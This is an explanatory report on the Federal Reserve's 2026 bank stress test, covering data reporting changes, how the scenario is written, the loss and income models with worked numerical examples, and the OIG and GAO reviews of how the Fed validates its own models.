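The largest cut would remove the documents that banks file with their annual projections to explain their methods and analysis. This would save each affected bank more than 10,000 pages on average, or over 200,000 pages across 20 banks. The staff argued that supervisors no longer needed much of this material and could still request similar documents from particular banks when reviewing their capital plans.

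The Federal Reserve's own projections would be unaffected, since its models use the data and not the banks' explanations. Supervision of the banks' models would suffer, because having to document its methods every year gave a bank one reason to take care over projections that do not affect its buffer. Whether targeted requests can replace that documentation depends on whether supervisors know what to ask for. However, supervisors are unlikely to read 10,000 pages from every bank closely, so the old requirement may have added little scrutiny.

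Aiken and colleagues also proposed to drop about 20 fields from the monthly home equity data because they were unnecessary for judging risk or for modelling. But banks would report more about their hedges, which are positions that gain value when other assets fall, so that the models could account for more of them. They would also report more about agreements to share credit card revenue and losses. A retailer whose name is on a card may bear part of the losses when customers default, and a model that ignored this would assign all the losses to the bank.

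Other minor revisions would adjust the forms to a proposed change in the test's starting date, from 31 December to 30 September. The Federal Reserve proposed the change to leave time for public comment on the scenarios.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to the FR Y-14 with the rest of the overhaul on 30 September and published the rule on 2 October, to take effect on 2 November. Its summary of the rule does not list the changes to the data collection, so it does not show how much of the 2025 proposal the Fed adopted, or whether the final rule includes the plan to drop the supporting documents.

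## How the Federal Reserve turns a scenario into a capital ratio

The FR Y-14 reports show what a bank owned at the end of the year. To project how a recession would affect the bank, the Federal Reserve first describes the recession as a set of quarterly figures. It then runs the bank's data through separate models of loans, trading positions, income and operational losses, and adds the results to the bank's capital.

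The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test kept the June 2025 models with three notable updates because the public was still commenting on their intended replacements in February 2026, according to *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) documents the June 2025 models. The Federal Reserve had published technical documents on the intended replacements in October 2025. Its index page, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*, lists separate documents for credit risk, market risk, operational risk, income and the final aggregation.

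### Writing the recession

The scenario has 28 variables, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo, including unemployment, house prices, interest rates and growth abroad. Banks with large trading or custody businesses also face one or two extra components.

In a 2013 policy statement, the Federal Reserve committed to what it calls the recession approach, under which the severely adverse scenario should resemble US recessions since the Second World War. In those recessions, unemployment typically rose while incomes, output, inflation and interest rates fell. Because these measures tend to move together, staff set the path of unemployment first, then choose paths for the others that fit it. They can also add to the scenario a risk that looks unusually high at the time.

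The statement contains guides for unemployment and house prices that work almost like formulas. Unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to 10 percent if that increase would leave it lower. The 2026 scenario started from 4.5 percent, and a 5-point rise would have reached only 9.5 percent, so the 10 percent floor applied and the increase was 5.5 points. If unemployment had started at 7 percent, the peak would have been between 10 and 12 percent under the guide. The floor makes the increase larger when the economy is healthy, which is also when banks tend to lend most freely.

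Under the house price guide, which the Federal Reserve added in 2019, the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person falls by at least 25 percent, or to its low point after the 2007–09 crisis if that is a larger fall. If the ratio stands at 100 and its post-crisis low was 72, it has to fall by 28 percent. If incomes also fall by 2 percent in the recession, house prices must fall by about 29 percent. House prices therefore fall further in the scenario when they have risen more relative to incomes.

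For most other variables, staff had more discretion. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed guides for additional variables, along with a macro model, a set of equations that generates paths consistent with the rest of the scenario. One commenter tried and failed to reproduce the published paths for output, income, inflation and short-term interest rates from the documentation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). The Federal Reserve responded with more detail on how it uses the model. The rules of 30 September 2026 update the scenario framework and require the Federal Reserve to ask for public comment on the scenarios every year, according to Diario Libre's *La Fed aprueba cambios en sus tests de estrés bancario* (2026), which reported on the announcement.

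The Federal Reserve also writes a baseline scenario, which follows the consensus of private forecasters. The gap between the two shows how much stress the test adds:

| Variable | 2026 baseline | 2025 severely adverse | 2026 severely adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Peaks at 4.6% | Rises to 10% | Rises to 10% |
| Real GDP | Grows about 2% a year from 2027 | Falls 7.8% | Falls 4.6% |
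| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall 33% | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 30% | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 50% | Fall 58% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | Stays near 4.1% | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | Rises to 1.5 points | Rises to 5.0 points | Rises to 5.7 points |

In the severely adverse scenario, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Prices of risky assets plunge, markets stop functioning normally, households cut spending, and firms cut jobs and investment. One of the five commenters called the scenario too severe and implausible under current market conditions. It has a precedent, since US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and the S&P 500 index lost about 57 percent between 2007 and 2009. But the 2026 scenario combines these extremes with a healthy starting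 point, and no one can say with confidence how likely that is.

Commercial property and share prices fall further in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, while output and house prices fall less. The 2026 test was therefore harder for banks that lend against offices and easier for banks that lend against houses.

### Loan losses: three numbers multiplied together

For most types of loan, the Federal Reserve multiplies the same three numbers as in the mortgage example above:

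expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the share of the debt the bank fails to recover. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default, which can be more than the borrower owes today.

A hypothetical company has used $4 million of a $10 million credit line. In a normal economy, its chance of defaulting over nine quarters is 2 percent, the bank would lose 30 percent of the debt, and the company would owe $5 million when it defaulted. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.30 × $5 million, or $30,000. In the severe scenario, the chance of default might be 8 percent and the loss 40 percent. The debt might be $7 million, because struggling companies draw on their credit lines before they default. The expected loss is then 0.08 × 0.40 × $7 million, or $224,000. The chance of default quadruples, but the expected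 loss is more than seven times as large because the other two numbers also rise.

Each type of loan has its own model because different types default for different reasons. Besides unemployment and house prices, the mortgage model uses the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. For corporate loans, the inputs include the borrower's credit quality and industry and the scenario's extra yield on corporate bonds, which rises when investors expect more companies to fail. The models recalculate the chance of default for each quarter, so it rises and falls with the scenario. For some smaller categories of lending, the Federal Reserve projects the loss rate for a whole group of loans at once.

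A bank with small balances and large unused credit lines can have a surprisingly high published loss rate. The Federal Reserve divides the projected loss by the average balance outstanding over the projection, but the loss includes money that borrowers draw just before they default. In the example, the loss is 5.6 percent of the $4 million the company now owes, even though the chance of default times the loss given default is only 3.2 percent.

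The Federal Reserve also has to decide when a loss reduces capital. Banks keep a reserve, called an allowance, for loan losses they expect, and when the outlook worsens they must add to it before borrowers default. The amount deducted from income each quarter, called a provision, is that quarter's loan losses plus any addition to the allowance. If a bank loses $5 billion on loans in a quarter and has to raise its allowance by $15 billion, its provision is $20 billion. When the outlook improves, the bank needs a smaller allowance, so its provisions can be lower than its losses. For the 32 banks in 2026, provisions total $635 billion over nine quarters and loan losses total $625 billion, but the provisions come earlier, so capital falls sooner and further.

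### Income

Banks continue to earn money in a recession, and the models project how much. Pre-provision net revenue (PPNR) is interest income minus interest paid, plus fees and other income, minus operating costs. The Federal Reserve models the pieces separately, largely with equations in which a bank's income this quarter, as a share of its assets, depends on its income last quarter and on the economy:

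income this quarter = a + b × income last quarter + c × economic conditions

The number b determines how long unusually high or low earnings persist in the projection. Suppose b is 0.8 and a bank enters the test earning $1 billion a quarter more than usual. The projection adds $0.8 billion in the first quarter, $0.64 billion in the second and so on, for a total of about $3.5 billion over the nine quarters. Loan growth and strong interest income in 2025 raised projected income in the 2026 test in this way.

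This is reasonable if the extra income comes from lasting business, such as a larger stock of loans. It is less reasonable if the income came from conditions that a recession would reverse, and an equation based mainly on recent history cannot easily separate the two. Small errors also matter because PPNR is the difference between large numbers. In the 2026 test the banks would earn $1,270 billion in net interest and $995 billion in other income, and spend $1,546 billion. If costs turned out 5 percent higher than projected, the banks would be $77 billion worse off, compared with $31 billion if loan losses were 5 percent higher.

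### Trading positions: market shocks and a failing counterparty

A trading position can lose its value in days, while a loan usually goes bad over months. The Federal Reserve therefore adds the global market shock for banks with large trading operations. The shock is a set of sudden changes in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and other market values. The Federal Reserve applies these changes to the positions a bank held on a particular date and counts the whole loss in the first quarter of the projection.

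In past tests a bank faced one such shock a year. Under the September 2026 rules each bank with a large trading book will face two, and the Federal Reserve will use the larger loss (Diario Libre). Suppose share prices collapse in the first shock, and interest rates and commodity prices jump in the second. A bank that holds many shares might lose $8 billion in the first and $3 billion in the second, while a bank that has bet on falling interest rates might lose $2 billion and $7 billion. The Federal Reserve would count the $8 billion loss for the first bank and the $7 billion loss for the second. If the test used only the first shock, it would count just $2 billion for the second bank, and a bank that guessed which shock was coming could arrange its positions to do well.

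Each shock also needs a liquidity horizon, the time the Federal Reserve thinks a bank would need to sell or hedge a position. Prices can move further in six months than in one, so a longer horizon means a larger shock. Until 2025 the horizons were three, six or twelve months. The Federal Reserve proposed cutting them to one month for assets that trade easily and three months for the rest, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). If price moves grew with the square root of time, as they do in the simplest models of markets, going from three months to one would shrink a shock by about 42 percent. The Federal Reserve also proposed reducing the number of modeled price changes from over 20,000 to about 2,300. It also wanted to be able to choose any date in a year for measuring positions, which would make it harder for a bank to adjust its trading book beforehand.

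The global market shock covers changes in market prices, and a separate model projects losses when the issuer of a bond in the trading book defaults. SIFMA, a trade group for banks and securities firms, objects in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve's 2026 Global Market Shock* that the Federal Reserve set the severity of the two models by different criteria and never explained why. SIFMA's members would hold less capital if the models were milder, but the complaint is fair in one respect. Adding losses set on different standards, for example one expected once in ten years and another once in a hundred, gives a total with no clear probability.

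The other extra component is the default of the largest counterparty. After applying the market shock, the Federal Reserve assumes that the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most defaults unexpectedly. For example, a hedge fund might owe a bank $4 billion, backed by $4 billion of bonds. If the shock cuts the bonds' value to $3 billion, the bank loses up to $1 billion when the fund fails. BNY Mellon and State Street, which mainly hold and process other investors' securities, face only this extra component because they trade little for themselves but lend securities to many borrowers.

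The Federal Reserve has separate models for other assets whose value moves with markets, such as stakes in private companies and loans that banks carry at market value. Its *Market Risk Models* (2025) describes eight models in this group, including those for trading.

Bonds that a bank holds outside its trading book can add to capital in the test. When interest rates fall, existing fixed-rate bonds become more valuable. The largest banks count these gains and losses in their capital even if they have not sold the bonds. Because interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, these banks would gain $42.6 billion, or about a third of a percent of the 32 banks' combined risk-weighted assets. If rates rose, the same bonds would lose value, a case the main scenarios had left out before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

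### Operational losses

Banks also have operational losses, from causes such as fraud, lawsuits, fines and computer failures. These have little to do with borrowers' ability to pay, and a few very large settlements account for much of the historical total. The Federal Reserve has averaged two estimates of these losses, one from a regression that relates past operational losses to economic conditions and one from a simulation that draws repeatedly on the record of past losses. It includes the result in operating costs, so operational losses lower a bank's PPNR and are not part of the $708 billion of losses in the 2026 results.

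The operational risk projections are probably the weakest in the test. A model can use data on millions of loans to estimate how mortgage defaults respond to unemployment, but there are few multibillion-dollar settlements to learn from, and a bank that paid one ten years ago may since have closed the business that caused it. The October 2025 proposals included a new operational risk model as well as changes to the credit, market and income models.

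### A balance sheet that does not shrink

Losses reduce a bank's capital, the top of the ratio. A bank could protect the ratio by lending less and selling assets until its risk-weighted assets, the bottom of the ratio, fell as fast as its capital. The Federal Reserve, like the European Banking Authority, rules this out by assuming that a bank's assets stay about the same through the recession. The combined risk-weighted assets of the 32 banks therefore barely change in the 2026 projection, from $12,584 billion to $12,541 billion.

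The assumption of continued lending is unrealistic, since lending usually falls in a deep recession, but the test is supposed to show whether banks could keep lending through one. If every bank could pass by cutting off its borrowers, the test would reward behavior that makes recessions worse. One drawback is that the results give little information about how a bank would respond, including whether it could sell assets quickly without large losses.

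### One invented bank from start to finish

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $130 billion of CET1 capital, a CET1 ratio of 13.0 percent. It has lent $300 billion on mortgages, $350 billion to businesses, $150 billion on commercial property and $100 billion on credit cards. Under the long-standing risk weights, these loans make up $750 billion of its risk-weighted assets, and trading positions and other assets make up the rest.

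At the average loss rates in the 2026 test, the bank would lose this much on its loans over nine quarters:

| Loans | Balance ($ billion) | Loss rate | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| Business loans | 350 | 9.0% | 31.5 |
| Commercial property | 150 | 8.8% | 13.2 |
| Credit cards | 100 | 17.1% | 17.1 |
| Total | 900 | | 66.3 |

The bank also has to add $1.7 billion to its allowance, which brings its provisions to $68 billion. Suppose its ratio reaches its low point in the last quarter of the projection. Its capital then changes as follows:

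| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| CET1 capital at the start | 130 |
| Net interest income | +95 |
| Fees and other income | +70 |
| Operating costs, including $7 billion of operational losses | −115 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −68 |
| Market shock ($8 billion) and counterparty default ($3 billion) | −11 |
| Losses on securities and loans carried at market value | −3 |
| CET1 capital at the low point | 98 |

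The bank earns $50 billion before losses and loses $82 billion, so its capital falls by $32 billion. Its risk-weighted assets stay at $1,000 billion, so its CET1 ratio falls by 3.2 percentage points to 9.8 percent.

If the Federal Reserve let the bank cut its risk-weighted assets by a tenth at no cost, the ratio would fall only to 10.9 percent. Without the $50 billion of income, it would fall to 4.8 percent, just above the legal minimum. An income forecast that was 20 percent too high would overstate the bank's ratio by one percentage point.

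The example ignores taxes. A bank that loses money normally pays less tax, so a 21 percent tax rate would reduce the fall in capital from $32 billion to about $25 billion and leave the ratio near 10.5 percent. The capital rules limit how much of that tax benefit a bank can count, however. The example also leaves out common dividends, as the official projection does. The Federal Reserve adds four quarters of planned dividends when it calculates the buffer.

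### Where the 2026 losses came from

The $708 billion of projected losses in 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Source of loss | $ billion | Share of total | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203 | 29% | 17.1% |
| Business loans | 158 | 22% | 9.0% |
| Commercial property loans | 77 | 11% | 8.8% |
| Other consumer loans, such as car loans | 54 | 8% | 7.3% |
| First mortgages | 23 | 3% | 1.5% |
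| Second mortgages and home equity credit lines | 5 | 1% | 3.2% |
| Other loans | 105 | 15% | 3.8% |
| Loans at market value, private equity and similar | 39 | 6% | |
| Trading and counterparties | 37 | 5% | |
| Securities | 7 | 1% | |

The banks lose only 1.5 percent on first mortgages despite the fall in house prices, because most borrowers in the scenario keep paying. Credit card debt has no collateral, so banks recover little after a default.

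The trading losses fall on only ten banks. JPMorgan Chase would lose $8.9 billion, Bank of America $6.6 billion and Citigroup $5.4 billion. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley account for $28 billion of the $39 billion in losses on loans at market value, private equity and similar assets.

Loss rates also differ widely between banks for the same type of loan. On credit cards they range from 9.5 percent at American Express to 22.7 percent at Goldman Sachs, and on business loans from 3.4 percent at Deutsche Bank's US holding company to 48.5 percent at Morgan Stanley. Some of this reflects differences between borrowers, and some may reflect the unused credit lines described above. The Federal Reserve applies a common rate to portfolios too small for detailed reporting, and at least eight banks, including PNC, M&T and Santander, have a card loss rate of exactly 17.4 percent. Using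 a common rate saves work and is usually harmless, but it ignores whether a bank with a small card portfolio has unusually good or bad customers.

### The spread across banks

The median bank's CET1 ratio would fall by 1.8 percentage points at its lowest, but the range is wide:

| Bank | Loan loss rate | PPNR ($ billion) | Provisions ($ billion) | CET1 ratio at start | Lowest | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
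| Synchrony | 20.7% | 25.5 | 16.7 | 12.6% | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Capital One | 17.1% | 64.8 | 78.3 | 14.3% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| First Citizens | 8.6% | 6.5 | 14.5 | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7.0% | 52.9 | 23.4 | 14.3% | 11.4% | 16.5% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 6.7% | 118.6 | 95.0 | 14.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Deutsche Bank's US holding company | 4.2% | −0.5 | 0.8 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| Charles Schwab | 0.7% | 17.4 | 1.7 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 40.4% |

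Loan losses are a poor guide to how far a bank's capital ratio falls. Synchrony, which mainly issues store credit cards, has the highest loan loss rate of the 32 banks, but its ratio falls by only 0.1 percentage points because card interest brings in more than the defaults cost. Deutsche Bank's US holding company has modest loan losses, but its ratio falls the most, by 8.2 points, because its projected costs exceed its income even before losses. Its projected pre-tax loss is only $2.4 billion, but that is large relative to its risk-weighted assets.

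The timing of losses also matters, because the buffer depends on a bank's lowest capital ratio. A model that brings losses forward by a few quarters can raise a bank's requirement without changing its total losses. Goldman Sachs would earn $17.1 billion before tax over the nine quarters and finish with more capital than it started with, but its ratio would first fall by 2.9 points because the market shock hits in the first quarter and provisions come early, while income arrives gradually. The 32 banks together would make a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the whole period, yet their capital ratio would drop by 1.6 points by the fourth quarter and then recover almost completely.

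The ratios of Ally, BMO's US company and First Citizens are at their lowest in the final quarter of the projection. First Citizens' provisions would be more than twice its income, and its ratio would fall to 6.7 percent, the lowest of any bank and 2.2 percentage points above the minimum.

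## Who checks the Federal Reserve's own models

First Citizens' projected ratio of 6.7 percent came from dozens of linked models, and an error in any of them could have changed it. Supervisors call this model risk, the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Since 2011, US supervisors have told banks how to manage it. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff accepted the same standard for the stress test, but reviews in 2015 and 2016 found that they did not fully meet it.

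### The standard for banks' models

The Federal Reserve issued its guidance for banks, SR 11-7, in April 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge," meaning that people who did not build a model should examine it critically and have the skill, incentives and influence to get it changed. Banks also had to inventory and document their models, and manage the risk from each model and from all of them together. Their directors had to make sure that the remaining risk stayed within limits they were willing to accept.

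SR 11-7 applied to banks, not to the Federal Reserve. But the director of the Federal Reserve's supervision division expected its stress test models to comply with SR 11-7 too, according to *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), a report by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

The federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still warns that models sharing assumptions or data can fail together. It is otherwise looser. Supervisors will no longer criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The quality of validation now depends on the rigor of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organization. The guidance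 also excludes generative AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. If the Federal Reserve still holds its own models to the guidance it gives banks, the standard for those models has loosened too.

### Who validates the stress test models

GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) describes how the Federal Reserve built and checked its models at the time. Eleven teams built the models, and the team for pre-provision net revenue was responsible for 22 of them. A group of senior managers, the Model Oversight Group, directed the teams, and a separate Model Validation Unit checked the teams' work.

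For the 2015 test, the unit recruited about 85 part-time reviewers from the Federal Reserve's Washington headquarters and most of the regional Reserve Banks. They spent eight weeks reviewing the models and another three checking the developers' corrections. One group, many of them economists, assessed whether each model's design made sense and how well the model performed. Another group, often with a background in auditing, assessed the controls against mistakes in building and changing the models. The unit gave riskier models a fuller review, and a panel of outside academics advised it on how to run the program.

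Reviewers sorted their findings into two levels. Level 1 findings were critical problems, and developers had to respond to them before the Federal Reserve used the model. But the Model Oversight Group could defer a correction, with the supervision director's approval, if the fix required rebuilding the model, data were lacking, or other work took priority. When the models went into use for the 2015 test, 24 high-risk findings were either unaddressed or awaiting validation of the developers' changes. Another 71 lower-risk findings had been open for at least a year.

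The validators and the developers both reported to the supervision director, who could use a model that the validators had not approved. Having one person in charge makes it easier to settle disputes before a fixed deadline, but it also lets the official who must deliver the test on time decide which objections can wait.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

The validation unit itself made some of the harshest criticisms. In 2014 it compared its work with SR 11-7 and found that large banks had full-time validators working all year, while its own reviewers had too little time. That December it reported on how the Federal Reserve managed the stress test models more generally, and found too little testing of the models, poor preparation for the departure of key staff and gaps in oversight. If supervisors had found these problems at a bank, they would typically have classified them as "matters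 requiring attention" or "matters requiring immediate attention", which the bank would have to fix.

The Federal Reserve OIG agreed with the unit's conclusions and in October 2015 added four of its own:

- Only a few people in the whole Federal Reserve System could validate some of the specialized models, and one of them was about to retire. Many reviewers had checked the same model year after year. Others received no formal feedback on their work, including one whose poor rating should have led to it before he returned the next year.
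- Developers sometimes changed models so late that reviewers had no time to validate the changes.
- The Federal Reserve's inventory of its models lacked several of the items that SR 11-7 required or recommended.
- Validation reports did not always make clear to managers what had limited the review.

The OIG made eight recommendations, and the supervision division generally agreed with them. All eight were still open in July 2016, according to GAO. By then the Federal Reserve had moved validation to a permanent group led from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, with some temporary specialists. This gave reviewers more time but made fresh scrutiny harder, because far fewer people could rotate among the models.

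Even with the permanent group in place, the Federal Reserve OIG's 2022 report *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* recommended a formal way of tracking the group's findings on two other supervisory models, including the status of each finding and the person responsible for it. Tracking matters because a validator's finding is of little use if nobody checks whether the developers acted on it. Stress tests don't use those two models, so the report is only indirect evidence about the stress tests.

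### GAO and the system of models

The OIG mainly looked at how reviewers checked each model. GAO asked who checked the models' combined results, since a bank's requirement depends on the final capital ratio rather than any one model's output. GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not adequately documented how the models interacted, tested how modelling choices affected the final ratios, or decided how much error it would accept.

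The model that projects banks' balances feeds directly or indirectly into almost all the others, so its assumptions about each bank's market share and mix of assets affect both losses and income. In 2014 the validation reviewers recommended testing how much the final ratios depended on those assumptions, but the modelling team had still not done so in July 2016. Staff told GAO that the assumptions implemented a policy decision and were simple and transparent. Even so, the Federal Reserve needs to know how that decision affects the results.

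Staff also argued that testing the whole system would be redundant because the models were largely additive, so tests of each model would capture its full effect. GAO disagreed because some models affect both parts of the capital ratio. The invented bank from the previous section ends with $98 billion of CET1 capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9.8 percent. If the models understate its risk-weighted assets by $50 billion, the true ratio is 98 / 1,050, or 9.3 percent. The Federal Reserve's usual method would miss this error because it compared each model's losses or revenue with the bank's risk-weighted assets at the start of the test.

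Even if the models were additive, testing each one separately would not show how uncertain the total is, because it would not show whether their errors are related. Suppose the invented bank's projected income and projected losses each have a typical error of $10 billion. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in its capital is the square root of 10² + 10², or about $14 billion, which is 1.4 percentage points of its capital ratio. If the models tend to overstate income when they understate losses, the error can reach $20 billion, or 2 points. If they tend to overstate both together, the errors largely cancel.

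GAO also found teams deciding for themselves how much error was acceptable. One team considered its model sound because predicted and actual default rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The default rate was only about 0.8 percent, so the model was off by 12 percent. A 12 percent error in the 2026 card losses would be about $24 billion.

The Federal Reserve generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, though it said that it already documented its system of models comprehensively. GAO has since closed all five of the recommendations on model risk as implemented:

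| Recommendation | What the Federal Reserve did |
|---|---|
| Apply the modelling principles to the whole system | Amended its principles and policies from 2017 |
| Document how the models interact | Completed the documentation in 2019 |
| Test the uncertainty of the final ratios | Completed three projects by January 2021 and made progress on a fourth |
| Tell the governors about that uncertainty | Finalized procedures in March 2024 |
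| Let the governors and senior staff set tolerance levels | Finalized procedures in March 2024 |

The last two GAO recommendations to be closed took more than seven years. By then, the Federal Reserve had been using the test to set capital buffers for about four years, and its governors, who approve the rules and results, had no final procedure for learning how uncertain the capital ratios were. GAO's closing of the recommendations confirms that procedures now exist, but not how large the uncertainty is. The 2026 results still give each bank's ratio to a tenth of a percentage point.

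### Seven principles and their conflicts

When GAO visited, the modelling teams worked from seven principles. In 2019 the Federal Reserve published its Stress Testing Policy Statement, which sets out principles for the models, including independence, stability and conservatism, and others for validating them. Each of the seven has a cost:

| Principle | What it favors | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
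| Independence | The supervisor's own models over banks' estimates | What only the bank knows about its business |
| Consistency and comparability | The same method for every bank | Accuracy for unusual banks |
| Simplicity and transparency | Fewer variables and clearer assumptions | Detail that separates safe loans from risky ones |
| Robustness and stability | Results that do not jump when new data arrive | A quick response to new evidence |
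| Conservatism | The more cautious of two plausible assumptions | Accuracy on average |
| Forward-looking | Risks that past data do not contain | Evidence for checking the model |
| Focus on stress | Accuracy in a severe recession | Accuracy in ordinary years |

Conservatism is easy to overdo because cautious estimates compound. Expected loss is the product of the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure. If developers choose cautious values that are each 10 percent too high, the expected loss is 33 percent too high (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33), even though each team could defend its own choice as modest.

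Stability and accuracy conflict whenever the Federal Reserve develops a better model. Under the 2019 statement, it phases in the most important model changes, which spares banks a sudden jump in their requirements. Suppose a new credit card model projects that a bank's capital ratio would fall one percentage point more than the old model projected. If the Federal Reserve counts half the difference in the first year, it knowingly sets that year's requirement half a point below what its best model implies.

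These seven principles are useful only if someone decides which one prevails when they conflict. Otherwise, a team can find one to support almost any model. GAO found that the Model Oversight Group sometimes justified a decision by one principle without making clear whether the decision was consistent with the others.

### Back-testing without the crisis

The usual way to check a forecasting model is back-testing, which compares its projections with what happened. The 2026 guidance includes it among the ways banks can validate their models. A direct comparison rarely works for a stress test because the scenario does not happen. If the card model projects a 17 percent loss rate at 10 percent unemployment, but unemployment reaches only 6 percent and the actual loss rate is 7 percent, the model may still be right.

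A fairer check is to rerun the model with the actual path of the economy. If it projects a loss of 9 percent at 6 percent unemployment and the actual loss was 7 percent, the model was two points too high under those conditions. But this is weak evidence of its accuracy at 10 percent unemployment, because losses may rise much faster once unemployment passes a certain level. In most years the economy is closer to the baseline scenario than to the severe one, so most of the evidence comes from the conditions that matter least for the test.

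Developers can test a model by holding back part of the historical data, for example by fitting the model to the years before 2007 and seeing how well it projects the losses that followed. This uses a real crisis, but there have been few of them. Modellers who already know how that crisis went can also choose the variables that explain it best, even without meaning to, and the next crisis may have different causes.

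The pandemic was an imperfect test of the Federal Reserve's models. US unemployment rose above 14 percent in April 2020, higher than in the stress scenarios. But the government sent households money and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and loan losses stayed far below what such unemployment would normally bring. A model that projected large losses from the actual unemployment rate would have been wrong about 2020 but might still be right about a recession without that support. Adjusting it to fit 2020 could make it underestimate losses in such a recession.

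Some parts of the models are easier to test with 2020 data, such as how much companies draw on their credit lines when they fear running short of cash. In 2022 and 2023, interest rates rose quickly while unemployment stayed low. Data from those years can be used to test the models of interest income and bond values, although rates fall in the 2026 scenario, but they offer little evidence about loan losses in a deep recession.

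Reviewers therefore have to rely more on checking a model's logic, trying other reasonable assumptions and comparing it with other models. These checks can expose a model that behaves strangely, but they cannot establish that a projected loss of $708 billion is about right.

### One error, many banks

This uncertainty would matter less if errors at different banks offset one another. For example, if ten banks each have $20 billion of credit card loans and a true loss rate of 17 percent under stress, each would lose $3.4 billion. Each bank builds its own model, which is typically wrong by 20 percent, or $0.68 billion, in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, some banks will overestimate their losses and others will underestimate them. The typical error in the total is then √10 × $0.68 billion, or about $2.2 billion, which is 6 percent of the combined loss of $34 billion.

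If the supervisor instead uses one model for all ten banks, also typically wrong by 20 percent, every bank's projection is wrong by the same proportion and in the same direction. The typical error in the total is then $6.8 billion. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance of understating losses at all ten banks is one in two with the single model, compared with one in 1,024 with ten independent models.

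The comparison makes the banks' models look better than they are, because a shared bias toward low loss estimates, like the one Niepmann and Stebunovs' results suggest, would not average out. Validators can also correct an error in a single model once for every bank, whereas with ten models they would have to find ten different errors. But until someone finds the error in the single model, comparing banks' results will not reveal it.

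### What public comment adds

The Federal Reserve (2017) suggested that comments from the public, including academics, could improve its models. It did not publish full documentation until October 2025, when it invited comments on the models and its planned changes to them. Whether publication is wise also depends on other considerations, but it lets people who do not report to the supervision director help validate the models. Under notice and comment, the Federal Reserve also has to answer significant objections in public, whereas it could defer an internal finding without outsiders knowing.

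Outsiders can find problems in the Federal Reserve's models. In a comment letter, the Bank Policy Institute (2026), a trade group for large banks, and five other associations object that some losses count twice. For example, the market shock might cut the value of a $100 bond to $70 because investors fear that the issuer will default. If another model then assumes that the issuer defaults and the bank recovers $40, it records a $60 loss from the original value. The two losses add up to $90, although the bank can lose only $60. Each model could pass its own review because the error comes from combining them. GAO said the Federal Reserve was poorly equipped to find this kind of problem.

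The associations also want the models to distinguish more finely between types of loan and to account more fully for guarantees and hedges. More detail could make the projections more accurate, but it would also make the models more complicated and leave less data for estimating each category. Their more basic complaints are that the documents write 50 percent as "0.50" in some places and "50" in others, and that the published coefficients are not precise enough.

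They also asked for the validation and back-testing evidence. Without it, a commenter can examine a model's formulas but cannot easily judge how well the model has performed or learn what the internal reviewers said about it.

The Federal Reserve proposed in 2025 to invite comment each year on material changes to the models. The associations want to comment on every change. Small changes can add up, and internal reviewers have missed late changes before. But if the Federal Reserve had to wait for comments before correcting a simple coding mistake, it might have to run a test with a model it knew to be wrong.

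Banks and their trade groups write most of the detailed comments. They have the staff to read the documents, and they gain by pointing out whatever overstates their losses. Academics don't share that interest, but they have less data and less incentive to comment. Public comment is therefore most likely to catch errors that make the test too harsh, so the internal validators still have to look hardest for errors that make it too lenient.

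## Why banks' projections differ from the Federal Reserve's

Large banks must publish a summary of their company-run stress tests, so anyone can compare their results with the Federal Reserve's. In 2026, the banks' and the Federal Reserve's projections of the lowest CET1 ratio differed by up to 1.5 percentage points at three of the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve's projection was not always lower.

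### Three banks in 2026

The figures below come from JPMorganChase's *2026 Annual Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Results Disclosure* (2026), Citi's *2026 Annual Stress Test Disclosure* (2026), Morgan Stanley's *2026 Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST)* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's results. In each pair, the Federal Reserve's figure comes first. Amounts are in billions of dollars over nine quarters.

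| | JPMorgan Chase | Citi | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio at the start | 14.6% | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 12.6% / 12.4% | 10.3% / 11.8% | 12.5% / 13.3% |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 15.0% / 14.4% | 13.2% / 13.1% | 17.6% / 16.2% |
| Loan loss rate | 6.7% / 5.0% | 7.2% / 5.7% | 3.3% / 2.3% |
| PPNR | 118.6 / 135.9 | 62.3 / 63.8 | 41.9 / 26.8 |
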